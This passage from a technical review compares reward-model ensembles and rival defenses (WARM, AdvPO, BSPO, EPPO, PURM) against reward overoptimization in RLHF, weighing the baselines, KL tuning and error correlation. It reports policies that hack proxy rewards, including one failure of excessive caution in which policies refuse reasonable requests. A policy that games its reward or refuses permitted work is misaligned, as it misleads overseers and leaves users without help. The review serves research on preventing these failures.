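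Abe and colleagues also matched the networks by performance rather than compute. They recommend choosing between an ensemble and a single network based on the available budget, and acknowledge that training one network to match an ensemble is not always easy. Kondratyuk and colleagues (2020), whom they cite, found cases in which several small image classifiers were more efficient than one large one.

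### Ways to share the weights

Cheaper designs save different things. These are rough costs for five members, relative to one fully fine-tuned reward model:

| Design | Training | Memory for weights when scoring | Computation per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five separate models | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| One base model with five small adapters | 3 to 5 | 1.01 to 1.05 | 5 |
| One encoder with five output heads | 1 | 1 | 1 |
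| Five models with averaged weights | 5 | 1 | 1 |

### Five adapters on one base model

Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, built their ensemble with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps a pretrained weight matrix W fixed and learns a correction to it, the product of two thin matrices B and A. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, and A has 8 rows, then B and A together have 65,536 weights, or 0.4% of the 16.8 million in W.

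The five members share one base model, and each has its own corrections. Zhai and colleagues trained weights equal to 4.53% of a 350-million-parameter model and 1.25% of a 7-billion-parameter one. This saves a lot of memory but little scoring time, because the corrections change the values that pass from layer to layer, and five separate scores still require five passes.

Adapters on the same base model tend to give similar scores, so Zhai and colleagues added a term to the training objective that rewards differences between the adapters. They stack the members' A matrices and divide the sum of the stack's singular values (its nuclear norm) by the square root of the sum of their squares (its Frobenius norm). The ratio is higher when the rows point in more varied directions. For example, if two members have one row each and both rows are (1, 0), the singular values are √2 and 0, and the ratio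 is 1. If the rows are (1, 0) and (0, 1), both singular values are 1, and the ratio is 2/√2 ≈ 1.41.

However, five adapters with quite different weights can still make the same errors, because they can learn the same bias from the labels. The ranking loss also applies only to the average of the five scores, so members can make opposite errors that cancel out. Some of their disagreement may therefore have little to do with whether an answer is unusual.

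The gain in accuracy was small for the smaller model and larger for the bigger one:

| Reward model | One model, full fine-tuning | Five adapters | Five adapters with diversity term |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, about 350M | 69.4% | 69.7% | 69.7% |
| Llama 2, 7B | 68.5% | 71.0% | 72.0% |

The comparison doesn't include a single model with one adapter, so some of the gain could come from using LoRA instead of full fine-tuning. Zhai and colleagues also report slightly better calibration, meaning that predicted probabilities match accuracy more closely. But all their calibration errors are between 0.48 and 0.52. A model with 70% accuracy that predicted 50% for every pair would have an error of only 0.20, so these figures are hard to interpret.

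They tested the ensemble with reinforcement learning on two tasks. For Reddit summaries, a 6-billion-parameter GPT-J reward model supplied both the preference labels and the gold scores. For helpful dialogue, people provided the labels, and the gold scores came from another reward model, SteamSHP-XL. SteamSHP-XL has only 3 billion parameters, while the reward models it was used to evaluate have 7 billion. Its training data also included the same collection of human preferences, so it could share some of those models' mistakes.

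On summaries, optimizing the ensemble's mean score led to clear overoptimization, while subtracting a multiple of the members' standard deviation eliminated it. Since both runs used the same kind of ensemble, averaging cannot explain the difference. On both tasks, the penalized ensemble also reached a higher gold score than standard RLHF with one fully fine-tuned reward model. The experiments do not include a KL penalty sweep or an early-stopping rule for that baseline, so they do not show how much of the advantage would remain if the baseline were tuned.

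### Why the two penalties need separate tuning

Zhai and colleagues give the KL penalty and the uncertainty penalty separate coefficients:

r(x, y) − β₁ log [π(y | x) / π_init(y | x)] − β₂ u(x, y)

Here u is the standard deviation of the members' scores. This separation matters because disagreement usually grows as the policy moves away from its starting point, so an uncertainty penalty restrains the policy much as a stronger KL penalty would.

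Suppose that u rises by 0.05 for each nat of KL divergence. With β₁ = 0.01 and β₂ = 1, the ensemble's policy receives an average penalty of 0.01 + 0.05 = 0.06 per nat. With a single reward model and the same β₁, the penalty is only 0.01. If the ensemble does better, it may simply be because its policy was penalized six times as heavily. The comparison should therefore include a single-model run with β₁ = 0.06 to match the average penalty. If the ensemble still does better, the likely reason is that its penalty falls on the answers that should be penalized.

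A fair experiment would vary both coefficients for the ensemble and include β₂ = 0, which leaves only the mean. It should also test the single model at as many settings as the ensemble. For example, if the ensemble is tested with 20 combinations of β₁ and β₂, the single model could be tested with 20 combinations of β₁ and stopping point.

Zhai and colleagues take the KL term out of the reward and penalize the square of the log ratio directly. When an answer's log ratio is 1, the ordinary and squared penalties are both β₁. When it is 10, the ordinary penalty is 10β₁ and the squared one is 100β₁. The squared penalty restrains large changes much more, so a value of β₁ tuned for one version is not suitable for the other.

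### Several heads on one encoder

*Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) goes further and shares nearly the whole reward model. One network, the encoder, turns a prompt and answer into a list of numbers. Three linear layers, or heads, each turn that list into a score, and the policy receives the lowest score as its reward. If the list has 2,048 numbers, each additional head needs about 2,048 weights, which is negligible in a model with 1.3 billion parameters.

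This design has to use the minimum of the heads' scores, because the mean of several linear heads is itself a linear head, and averaging would give a model of the same form as an ordinary reward model. The minimum can compute scores that no single linear head can, but it still depends on the shared encoder. If the encoder gives nearly the same numbers for a correct fact and a false one, every head will score the two nearly the same.

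Ahmed and colleagues trained on the Alpaca instructions with 25% of the labels wrong. The policy and the reward models had 1.3 billion parameters, and a 6.7-billion-parameter model from the same OPT family supplied the gold scores. They compared a reward model with three heads to ordinary PPO and to an ensemble of three separate reward models, averaging results over three seeds. Ordinary PPO overoptimized, while the three-headed model reached higher gold scores, similar to those of the ensemble.

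The full ensemble may have been a weak baseline, though, because it had only three members. Ahmed and colleagues chose three, saying that earlier work had found no benefit from four or five, but Coste and colleagues had found that three did noticeably worse than four.

The three-headed model also trained for less time, making one pass through the data, while each member of the full ensemble made three. Making one pass instead of nine in total saves a lot of compute, but the shorter training makes the result harder to explain, because a reward model that sees each wrong label only once has less opportunity to memorize it. In a further test, an ensemble whose members trained for one pass did not prevent overoptimization, so shorter training alone probably doesn't explain the result. A single-headed model trained for one pass would be the most informative baseline, since it would use almost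 exactly as much compute as the three-headed one.

Ahmed and colleagues did not compare their method with a tuned KL penalty or with early stopping. They report large savings in time and memory but give no measurements. The design needs so little time and memory that even a modest gain would justify it, but their experiment does not show how much it improves on a well-tuned single model.

### Averaging the weights instead of the scores

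Weight-averaged reward models (WARM) need only one forward pass to score each answer. In *WARM*, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned several reward models from the same pretrained model, then averaged their weights to produce a single model. Averaging the weights of unrelated neural networks usually produces a useless one, but it works here because the shared pretraining keeps the fine-tuned models' weights close enough together that averages of them also work well.

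Ramé and colleagues varied the data order, learning rate and dropout rate (how much of the network is randomly switched off during training) to make the members different but still compatible. They also started some members from earlier checkpoints. This method does not allow separate pretraining, which helped Eisenstein and colleagues' ensembles.

Averaging weights can suppress individual errors more strongly than averaging scores. Suppose one of five reward models has learned to reward an irrelevant phrase. Its encoder detects the phrase, and its head gives points for it. Averaging the five scores leaves that preference at 1/5 of its strength. Averaging the weights reduces both the detection and the points to 1/5, so the preference falls to 1/5 × 1/5 = 1/25 of its strength. This calculation comes from a simplified two-layer model, but an experiment with 25% wrong labels gave results consistent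 with it. The weight average memorized fewer of the wrong labels than the score average did and was more accurate on new kinds of summaries.

A preference that all five models learned keeps its full strength either way. Ramé and colleagues acknowledge that if every member relies on length, the averaged model probably will too. WARM also produces only one score, so it cannot penalize disagreement among members.

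The experiments used summaries of Reddit posts. PaLM-L, a large Google language model, supplied the preference labels and later compared the policies' summaries, so the comparison could not reveal PaLM-L's own biases. PaLM-XS, a reward model smaller than PaLM-L but larger than the reward models being tested, supplied numerical scores. It was pretrained separately from the tested models.

The single-model baseline was unusually strong. Ramé and colleagues trained ten reward models, ranked them by accuracy on 92,000 comparisons of summaries from various policies, and used the most accurate as the baseline. The main version of WARM averaged the weights of the top six, so both methods required the same ten training runs and the same computation per answer. The ranking was imperfect, since the second-ranked model did better than the top-ranked one in one best-of-n test.

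With PaLM-L as the judge, the WARM policy won 79.4% of comparisons against the single-model policy. The WARM policy had been trained with reinforcement learning for 3,500 steps and the single-model policy for 3,000, so the figure does not compare two policies at the end of a long decline. Ramé and colleagues also compared the same WARM policy with the other policies at many points between 2,000 and 6,000 steps. None beat it, so stopping the single-model run at a different point in that range would not have closed the gap.

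Ramé and colleagues also tried KL penalties of 0.001, 0.003 and 0.01 with both methods. WARM worked best with a weaker penalty than the single model did, but the 79.4% figure comes from experiments that used 0.003 for both. The single model might do better with its own best penalty, but they give no win rate for that comparison. Even so, WARM has the strongest evidence of these lower-compute designs, because its baseline had equal compute and a choice of stopping points.

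With an average of ten models, the decline came later than with an average of six, but the peak was no higher. Ramé and colleagues suspect that the peak did not rise because the last four models were less accurate.

The experiments provide less evidence that WARM beats an ordinary ensemble. To save computation, Ramé and colleagues tested score averaging with only two members. WARM with two members did better, but the researchers did not compare it with a five-member ensemble or a conservative scoring rule.

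### Growing experts and merging them

Fu and Xue's method, UMM-RM, also ends with a single ordinary reward model, but it trains the parts together before merging them. It first makes eight copies, called experts, of certain layers. One shared expert processes every word or word fragment, and a small network called a router chooses two, four or six of the other seven to process it too. After training, the method takes a weighted average of the eight experts' parameters. The shared expert counts for 75% of the average, so the other seven count for about 3.6% each if they are weighted equally.

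A final stage adjusts those seven shares using 1,000 preference pairs, but it can hardly change them because it runs for at most 200 steps with a learning rate of 0.0001. With Adam, the optimizer Fu and Xue used in the rest of reward-model training, the numbers that set the shares would move by at most about 0.02, so the largest share would be at most about 4% bigger than the smallest.

Training UMM-RM took about two hours, twice as long as training one ordinary model and half as long as training an ensemble of four. Scoring took no longer than with one model. Fu and Xue trained the reward models on AlpacaFarm's human labels and used a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 reward model, trained on the same labels, for the gold scores. The best versions of UMM-RM generally had higher gold scores than four-member ensembles and a three-member WARM model, but their scores still fell after reaching a peak.

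A separate judge, GPT-4.1 nano, compared the final policies' answers. These are the results for the version that used six experts at a time:

| Opponent | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 36.4% | 34.3% | 29.3% |
| One ordinary reward model | 36.4% | 42.3% | 21.3% |
| Ensemble of four, mean | 22.0% | 60.4% | 17.6% |
| Ensemble of four, worst-case | 28.3% | 60.2% | 11.5% |
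| Ensemble of four, uncertainty-weighted | 23.9% | 62.4% | 13.7% |

The policy trained with UMM-RM beat the policy trained with one ordinary reward model by a wider margin than it beat the starting policy. This suggests that training with the ordinary model may have made the policy worse, in which case the starting policy would have been a stronger baseline. Fu and Xue followed Coste and colleagues in using a KL penalty of 0.01 for every method, and did not compare UMM-RM with early stopping or with other penalties.

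The ordinary reward models also seem to have been poorly trained. The one with 1.1 billion parameters chose the reply people preferred in only 44.6% of pairs of helpful and less helpful replies, which is worse than guessing. UMM-RM reached 57.6% and the four-member ensembles about 55%. A fairer test would spend the same two hours on two well-tuned ordinary models, then keep the better one or average their weights.

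## Ensembles tested again by later authors, 2024–2026

Researchers who propose other defenses against overoptimization often use ensembles as baselines. They have little reason to make ensembles look good, so a good result in one of their papers is stronger evidence than the same result from an ensemble's inventors. A poor result is harder to interpret, because the researchers may not have tuned the ensemble well. But the closest follow-up to the 2023 experiments tests what happens when developers keep retraining the reward model, and doesn't propose a competing defense.

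### Four rounds of retraining

In iterated RLHF, the developer repeats the whole process several times. After each round, raters compare the new policy's answers, and the developer trains a new reward model on data that includes these comparisons. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* covers four rounds. It is only partly independent of the experiments by Coste and colleagues, because both studies use the same gold model and share an author, Robert Kirk.

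In each round, a 410-million-parameter Pythia policy wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and the gold model picked the better one. The researchers trained a new reward model, built from the 70-million-parameter Pythia model, and then ran PPO for 6,000 steps. They repeated nearly every configuration with eight random seeds.

By the fourth round there were four reward models. The researchers compared using only the latest one, averaging all four scores, taking the lowest score, and averaging the models' weights. They also trained a single reward model on the preference data from all rounds.

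After four rounds, every method did much better than after one. Policies from the first round fell to negative gold scores beyond about 200 nats, while those from later rounds stayed positive. But with these small reward models, using the mean of four scores was not significantly better than using the latest model alone, and averaging the weights gave similar results. Pooling the data worked best, especially between 50 and 200 nats.

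In that last comparison, both methods used the same number of labels. By the fourth round, the ensemble had four members trained on 1,000 comparisons each, while the pooled model had trained on 4,000. The pooled model did better and needed a quarter as much scoring. Coste and colleagues had avoided this disadvantage by training every ensemble member on all of the data.

The members were also trained at different times, so a plain average is questionable. The oldest was trained only on the starting policy's answers. If it overrates repetitive answers by 2 points and the three newer models have learned not to, the mean of the four still overrates them by 0.5.

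All the methods improved when the reward models were built from the 160-million-parameter Pythia model. The mean and the worst-case rule improved most, and by the fourth round they came close to the pooled model, a single model with all the data. This fits the earlier experiments, in which larger reward models also gained more from being combined. One possible reason is that very small models all lack the capacity to recognize certain mistakes, so they share those errors. The evidence covers only two sizes, and the pooled model still performed best at the larger one.

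The iterated RLHF study does not compare ensembles with a tuned KL penalty. It used a penalty coefficient of 0.0001 throughout, one hundredth of the best value Coste and colleagues found. At a KL divergence of 200 nats, this lowers the average reward by only 0.02. Computing time may explain why the study did not tune the penalty. One four-round run took about 35 hours on a single GPU, so eight seeds took about 280 hours per configuration, not counting gold scoring.

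The study gives a separate reason to stop early. When the researchers continued training the previous round's policy instead of restarting from the original one, policies that had overoptimized did not recover. Their average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds, even though each round used a new reward model.

### Four rival defenses and their baselines

The remaining papers each propose a defense that needs only one reward model:

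- Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, estimate how unfamiliar an answer is from the reward model's last layer. Their method, AdvPO, optimizes against the most pessimistic reward function that is still plausible.
- *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* proposes BSPO, which teaches the policy to avoid words that the preference data make very unlikely.
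- Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, penalize a change inside the policy's own network. Their method is called EPPO.
- Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, train a reward model, PURM, that outputs a range of scores instead of a single one.

The table gives each baseline's score against the paper's own method, counting a tie as half a win. The last row instead gives accuracy on RewardBench, a public test of reward models.

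| Source | Ensemble | One reward model with a KL penalty | Tuning of the baselines | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miao and colleagues, average of four tests | Mean 27.1%, worst-case 32.1%, uncertainty-weighted 31.9% | 32.1% | Three values of λ, five KL penalties | GPT-4 |
| Zhang and colleagues, dialogue | Uncertainty-weighted 43.8% | 44.5% | KL penalty fixed at 0.05 | GPT-4, with people deciding unclear cases |
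| Zhang and colleagues, summaries | Uncertainty-weighted 21.5% | 21.5% | KL penalty fixed at 0.05 | Same |
| BSPO paper | Worst-case 43.3% | Not in this test | No λ needed | GPT-4o |
| Sun and colleagues, accuracy | Mean 84.8%, worst-case 82.4%, uncertainty-weighted 84.0% | 82.9% (no policy, so no penalty) | λ fixed at 0.5 | RewardBench labels |

Every new method beats its baselines when the authors compare trained policies, as one would expect in the paper that introduces it. Comparing the second column with the third is more useful for judging whether ensembles help, because the authors invented neither the ensemble nor the KL penalty and so had no stake in which did better. In the two papers that allow this comparison for trained policies, the best ensemble does almost exactly as well as the single reward model with a KL penalty.

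### Ensembles and a tuned KL penalty, task by task

The experiments by Miao and colleagues are the most informative of the four because they include all three ensemble rules, a KL penalty tested at several strengths, and a weight-averaged reward model (WARM). The "energy loss" in their title is the total size of the activations entering the policy's last layer minus the total size of the activations leaving it. Energy loss rose during PPO training, most sharply on answers that GPT-4 identified as reward hacking, so their method, EPPO, subtracts a multiple of the change in energy loss from the reward.

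They trained Llama 3 policies with 8 billion parameters on dialogue and on Reddit summaries, using human preference data. These are the scores against EPPO for each baseline:

| Baseline | Helpful dialogue | Harmless dialogue | AlpacaFarm | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reward model, no penalty | 15.5% | 16.0% | 22.0% | 23.5% |
| One reward model, KL penalty | 26.0% | 37.5% | 34.5% | 30.5% |
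| Five, mean | 22.5% | 22.5% | 29.5% | 34.0% |
| Five, worst-case | 33.5% | 25.0% | 39.0% | 31.0% |
| Five, uncertainty-weighted | 25.5% | 24.0% | 36.0% | 42.0% |
| Six, averaged weights | 27.5% | 29.0% | 33.0% | 40.0% |

Every ensemble appears clearly better than unpenalized PPO, but the conservative rules beat the KL penalty only on some tasks. The worst-case rule beats it by 7.5 points on helpful dialogue, and uncertainty weighting beats it by 11.5 points on summaries. On harmless dialogue, the KL penalty beats both rules by at least 12.5 points.

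An error shared by all five reward models could explain the harmless-dialogue result. One failure that Miao and colleagues describe is excessive caution, in which the policy refuses a reasonable request and writes about safety instead. The reward models could all have learned from the same data to score refusals highly. A KL penalty limits how far the policy moves toward refusals whether or not the reward models agree.

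These comparisons are indirect because each method was compared with EPPO, not with the other. Two methods that score equally against a third can still differ when compared directly. The ensembles also seem to have run without a KL penalty, because the paper treats PPO and PPO with a KL penalty as separate algorithms and pairs the ensembles with plain PPO. Coste and colleagues had found that ensembles need a small penalty under PPO. The results therefore suggest that a KL penalty can replace an ensemble with a fifth of the scoring compute, but they don't show whether using both would beat either one.

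The measured advantage of uncertainty weighting can depend heavily on the KL penalty used for the single-model baseline. In the AlpacaFarm sweep, the single model scored 25.5% against EPPO at a penalty of 0.0001, 30.5% at 0.001, 34.5% at 0.01, 30.0% at 0.1 and 28.5% at 0.5. Uncertainty weighting scored 36.0%, which is 10.5 points above the single model at the weakest penalty and 1.5 points above it at the best. The best penalty for summaries was 0.1, ten times higher than for AlpacaFarm, so a value that worked well on one task would have been a poor default for the other.

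Two expert annotators checked some of GPT-4's judgments, but none that involved the ensembles. On AlpacaFarm, they preferred EPPO to the KL-penalized policy on 49% of prompts and preferred the KL-penalized policy on 19%, close to GPT-4's 51% and 20%.

### Three small reward models against one larger one

Zhang and colleagues compared a single reward model of 7 billion parameters with an ensemble of similar total size, made up of three models of 3 billion parameters each. They tested each against AdvPO on 200 dialogue prompts and 100 Reddit posts, with the same KL penalty. The ensemble's scores against AdvPO differ from the single model's by less than a point on dialogue and are the same on summaries.

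With so few prompts, each score has a sampling error of about 2.5 points on dialogue and 4 on summaries, so the experiment could have missed a moderate difference in either direction. Still, the result agrees with the rough comparison from Eisenstein and colleagues' data, in which one larger reward model usually did at least as well as several smaller ones fine-tuned from the same base model.

In one of their gold-model experiments, the ensemble's disagreement on summaries was also a poor warning signal. It did not rise steadily as the gap between proxy and gold rewards widened, even with five members instead of three. The alternative signal, taken from the last layer of the 7-billion-parameter model, did rise.

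That signal measures how well the training data cover an answer. The last layer turns each answer into a list of numbers e, and the reward is a weighted sum of them. A matrix M records how often the training answers pointed in each direction, and the uncertainty is

u = b √(eᵀ M⁻¹ e)

where b sets the width of the range. Suppose e has two entries and M is diagonal, with 100 for the first direction and 1 for the second. With b = 1, an answer with e = (1, 0) has an uncertainty of 0.1, while one with e = (0, 1) has an uncertainty of 1, because the training data contain a hundred times less evidence about it.

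AdvPO's large advantage on summaries depends on good reference answers as well as this signal, and the ensemble did not have those references. Without them, AdvPO scored 21.5% against the full method, the same as the ensemble and the single model. Ordinary PPO with references scored 42%, so the references don't explain the whole advantage either.

The choice of checkpoint also favored AdvPO. For PPO, Zhang and colleagues kept the checkpoint with the highest proxy reward on validation prompts, which tends to select an overoptimized policy. For AdvPO, they looked for a high reward without a continuous rise in uncertainty, which is a form of early stopping. They could have applied the same rule to the PPO runs, because the uncertainty calculation needs only the single reward model they already had.

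### An ensemble against a policy stopped halfway

BSPO adds a second output to the reward model, which predicts the next token (a word or word fragment) in the preference data. If the policy writes a token that this output gives a probability below 1 in 10,000, BSPO assigns the resulting text a very low value. It does this because reward models score unfamiliar text poorly. In one run, a proxy agreed with the gold model on 75.9% of pairs when the new answers contained only familiar tokens, and on 58.1% when they did not.

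The researchers tested ensembles of four reward models, using proxies of 774 million to 2.7 billion parameters and an 8-billion-parameter gold model. They report that policies trained with the ensembles still overoptimized. Policies trained with uncertainty weighting wrote answers close to the maximum length, much like those trained with a single unpenalized model, while the worst-case policies wrote shorter ones. Perhaps all four members gave longer answers higher rewards, or perhaps the penalty's weight, λ, was too small to have much effect. The published settings cover BSPO and reward model training, but not the λ or KL penalty used for the baselines.

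*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* states in a footnote that its main experiments ensure a fair comparison with KL-only training, and that BSPO's algorithm retains the KL penalty. If "fair" means that both methods used the same penalty, BSPO had a second restraint that the baseline lacked. A better test would give KL-only training the penalty value that works best for it. The paper plots several KL penalties against BSPO, but does not do the same for the ensembles.

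A smaller experiment with GPT-4o as the judge is more useful for judging ensembles, because it includes policies from the middle of training. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model on a public preference dataset, ran PPO, and saved each policy after 79 and 158 steps. These are the worst-case ensemble's win rates:

| Ensemble policy | Against single model at step 79 | Against single model at step 158 |
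|---|---|---|
| Step 79 | 52.8% | 53.6% |
| Step 158 | 50.6% | 54.0% |

At the end of training, the ensemble wins 54.0% of comparisons with the single model. If only the single model stops halfway, the ensemble wins 50.6%. If both stop at step 79, the better checkpoint for each, the ensemble wins 52.8%.

The reported percentages are consistent with a test set of about 250 prompts, which would give each percentage a sampling error of about 3 points. None of the four is clearly above 50%, so the experiment can't establish the size of the ensemble's advantage. It does illustrate how even a crude choice between two stopping points can remove most of an apparent gain.

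### Better accuracy without a better warning

Sun and colleagues trained ensembles of five reward models from Llama 3.1 8B. On RewardBench, taking the mean raised accuracy from 82.9% to 84.8%, the best result of any method they tested, while the worst-case rule lowered it to 82.4%. RewardBench measures accuracy on fixed pairs, so there is no optimization for a conservative rule to restrain. The results therefore support the view that much of an ensemble's benefit comes from averaging out errors. The worst-case rule could also have done worse because the members' scores have different zero points.

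PURM gives each answer a mean score μ and a standard deviation s. In training, it predicts that the first answer wins with a probability equal to the average of σ(z), where z follows a normal distribution with mean μ₁ − μ₂ and variance s₁² + s₂². PURM reached 84.2% with one model. In RLHF, the policy trained with PURM also reached a higher peak win rate than the policies trained with ensembles.

The ensembles' uncertainty estimates did poorly in two other tests. When Sun and colleagues reversed a growing share of the training labels, disagreement among the members did not track the share reversed. Disagreement was also about the same for ordinary chat as for legal questions, math problems and text in Chinese or Japanese. The label result conflicts with Coste and colleagues' finding that wrong labels sharply increased disagreement. The two studies' reward models differ greatly in size and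 training, and nobody has tested which difference is responsible.

PURM's uncertainty estimate may have a weakness. It measures how much an answer's score distribution overlaps with those of other recent answers, and treats low overlap as certainty. For two distributions that each have a standard deviation of 1, the overlap measure is 1 if their means are equal and 0.14 if their means are 4 points apart. An answer that the reward model greatly overrates could therefore receive a smaller penalty than an ordinary one. Comparing only with recent answers limits this problem when all scores rise together, but not when a few answers score far above the rest.

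### What uneven tuning does to a baseline

The four papers show several ways a new method can be tuned more thoroughly than its baselines. Miao and colleagues chose EPPO's main setting from eight values, the KL penalty from five and λ from three. Zhang and colleagues chose the width of AdvPO's range from four values and fixed the KL penalty. The BSPO researchers tested four low values and five probability thresholds for their own method. Sun and colleagues took λ = 0.5 from the 2023 experiments, where it had worked best for best-of-n with much smaller reward models.

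Trying more settings also inflates a result through the winner's curse. If each win rate has a random error of 3 points, the best of eight will look about 4.3 points better than it is, and the best of three about 2.5. That difference is less than 2 points, and a badly chosen setting can lower the result by more. In the KL sweep on AlpacaFarm, the single model scored 9 points lower with the worst penalty than with the best.

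A weak result for ensembles is poor evidence against them when it comes from a paper that proposes a competing method. Zhang and colleagues, who proposed AdvPO, found that an ensemble of five small adapters scored only 26.8% against it on dialogue, while ordinary PPO scored 44.5%. But Zhai and colleagues, who developed such adapter ensembles, had found that theirs beat standard RLHF. The method may have transferred badly to the new setup, or Zhang and colleagues may have spent less time making it work.

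The worst-case rule beat a tuned KL penalty on helpful dialogue, even though nobody tuned the ensemble and it apparently had no KL penalty. Uncertainty weighting also beat a tuned KL penalty on summaries, with only three values of λ. These strong results deserve more weight and are good reason to think that ensembles help on some tasks, but the averages give good reason to doubt that they do so reliably.

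### Why λ and the KL penalty belong in the same search

The variance penalty in uncertainty-weighted scoring may look like an arbitrary rule, but it approximates a precise form of pessimism. Imagine an opponent who may shift weight toward the ensemble members that give an answer low scores. The opponent starts from equal weights and pays a price for moving away from them. If wᵢ is the weight on member i, the pessimistic score is the lowest possible value of

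w₁r₁ + … + w_k r_k + (1/θ) KL(w ‖ equal weights)

A larger θ makes it cheaper to shift the weights. The minimum has an exact formula:

−(1/θ) log[(e^(−θr₁) + … + e^(−θr_k)) / k]

When θ is close to zero, the weights stay equal and the result is the mean. As θ grows without limit, all the weight moves to the lowest score and the result is the worst case. In between, for small θ or for scores that are close together, the formula is approximately

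mean − (θ/2) × variance

This is uncertainty weighting with λ = θ/2. The three rules for combining scores are therefore different degrees of the same pessimism.

The approximation becomes inaccurate when one member's score is extreme. With scores of 1.0, 0.8, 1.2, 0.9 and 4.1 and θ = 1, the exact pessimistic score is 1.18, while the variance penalty gives 0.81. If the last score were 11, the exact result would be 1.19, because the opponent gives that member almost no weight. The variance penalty would give −5.07, far below the lowest of the five scores. So a value of λ that works while disagreement is small can become much too harsh once the policy produces answers that the members score very differently. How soon that happens depends on the KL penalty.

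Zhang and colleagues apply pessimism to the policy as a whole instead of to each answer. They look for the plausible last layer that gives the policy's answers the lowest average reward. If we ignore the reference answers, the penalty becomes b √(gᵀ M⁻¹ g), where g is the average of e over the policy's answers. They prove that this is less conservative than penalizing each answer separately.

For example, suppose b = 1, M is the identity matrix, and the policy writes answers with e = (0, 1) half the time and e = (0, −1) the other half. Penalized separately, each answer loses 1 point. But the average e is (0, 0), so the policy-level penalty is zero, because any change to the last layer that lowers one answer's reward raises the other's by the same amount. If the policy moves in a single direction, for instance toward longer answers, the e vectors don't cancel and the full penalty applies.

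The KL penalty also affects how much harm a scoring error does. An ideal KL-penalized policy multiplies an answer's starting probability by exp(score/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the score contains a random, normally distributed error with variance v. Because the exponential curve bends upward, errors that raise the score increase the probability by more than equally large errors in the other direction reduce it. Averaged over the errors, and before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one, the effect is the same as adding a bonus of

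v / (2β)

to the answer's true reward. Subtracting λv with λ = 1/(2β) would cancel that bonus. At β = 0.5, the required λ is 1. At β = 0.05, it is 10.

These values are not recommendations, because the variance among the members differs from the error variance of their mean and misses errors they share, and because PPO does not reach the ideal policy. But the calculation shows that a weaker KL penalty calls for a larger λ, since it lets the policy exploit scoring errors more. A search over λ at one KL penalty can miss a better combination of the two, and a λ copied from another experiment may be wrong simply because β has changed. Miao and colleagues varied λ with the KL penalty apparently switched off, while Zhang and colleagues held the KL penalty at 0.05 and Sun and colleagues held λ at 0.5.

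## Ensembles checked against verifiable answers, 2026

Nearly every ensemble experiment so far relied on a reward model or a language model to judge whether the answers had improved, and that judge could be wrong. Mathematics problems avoid this difficulty because a program can compare a final answer with the correct one. Afrin and Shihab tested ensembles on such problems in August 2026. Averaging the scores of five reward models selected slightly more correct answers than using one model, and inflated the selected answers' scores much less. They also worked out how much error averaging can remove and which errors can't be detected from the members' scores.

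### How much error averaging removes

Afrin and Shihab write the score that reward model j gives an answer as

score_j = q + b_j + e_j

Here q is the answer's true quality, b_j is an offset shared by all answers to the prompt, and e_j is an error that varies by answer. The offsets don't change which answer has the highest mean score, so only the errors can distort selection.

Suppose there are J reward models, each with an error variance of σ², and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ. The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances and covariances. Here there are J variances of σ² and J(J − 1) covariances of ρσ². Averaging divides the sum of the errors by J, which divides its variance by J²:

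Var(average error) = [Jσ² + J(J − 1)ρσ²] / J² = σ²(1/J + (J − 1)ρ/J)

With J = 5 and ρ = 0.5, this is σ²(0.2 + 0.4) = 0.6σ². Independent members would reduce the variance to σ²/J, so these five reward models do the work of 1/0.6 = 1.67 independent ones. In general, the effective number of members is

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

As J grows, this number approaches 1/ρ. At ρ = 0.5, a hundred reward models are equivalent to 1.98 independent ones, and no ensemble, however large, is equivalent to more than two.

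Real panels seem to be equivalent to only a few independent members. Afrin and Shihab measured an effective size of about 1.5 for four reward models from three model families. Other researchers have applied the same formula to panels of language models that vote on which answer is right or better. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, using the majority of 100 human labels as the correct answer. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested several panels on pairs of answers with known preferences. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check product labels for online shops.

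| Panel | Members | Average error correlation | Effective members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afrin and Shihab, reward models | 4 | 0.52 to 0.56 (implied) | 1.5 to 1.6 |
| Kohli, nine language models | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues, five small open models with two prompts each | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues, leading models from three companies | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |

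In *SynthAVE*, the correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. This fits the earlier finding that separately pretrained reward models make better ensembles than ones that share a pretrained base.

The effective number describes how much averaging reduces error, but it doesn't determine how accurate the panel is. When Hossain and colleagues combined six leading models with five weaker ones, the effective number doubled from 1.9 to 3.8. Yet the combined panel's majority vote was right on 91.5% of pairs, compared with 93.3% for three of the leading models alone.

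A panel can also perform worse than its best member. In Kohli's three tests, the panel was 0.2 points more accurate than the best single model in one and 2.5 and 6.5 points less accurate in the others. The *SynthAVE* panel, by contrast, outperformed all of its members.

### Errors that cause no disagreement

If the members have the same offset for a prompt, the expected variance among their scores, which uncertainty weighting penalizes, is

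σ²(1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J

With J = 5 and ρ = 0.5, this is 0.4σ², and the average error has a variance of 0.6σ². The two add up to σ² for any J and ρ, so averaging removes exactly the part of the error that appears as disagreement.

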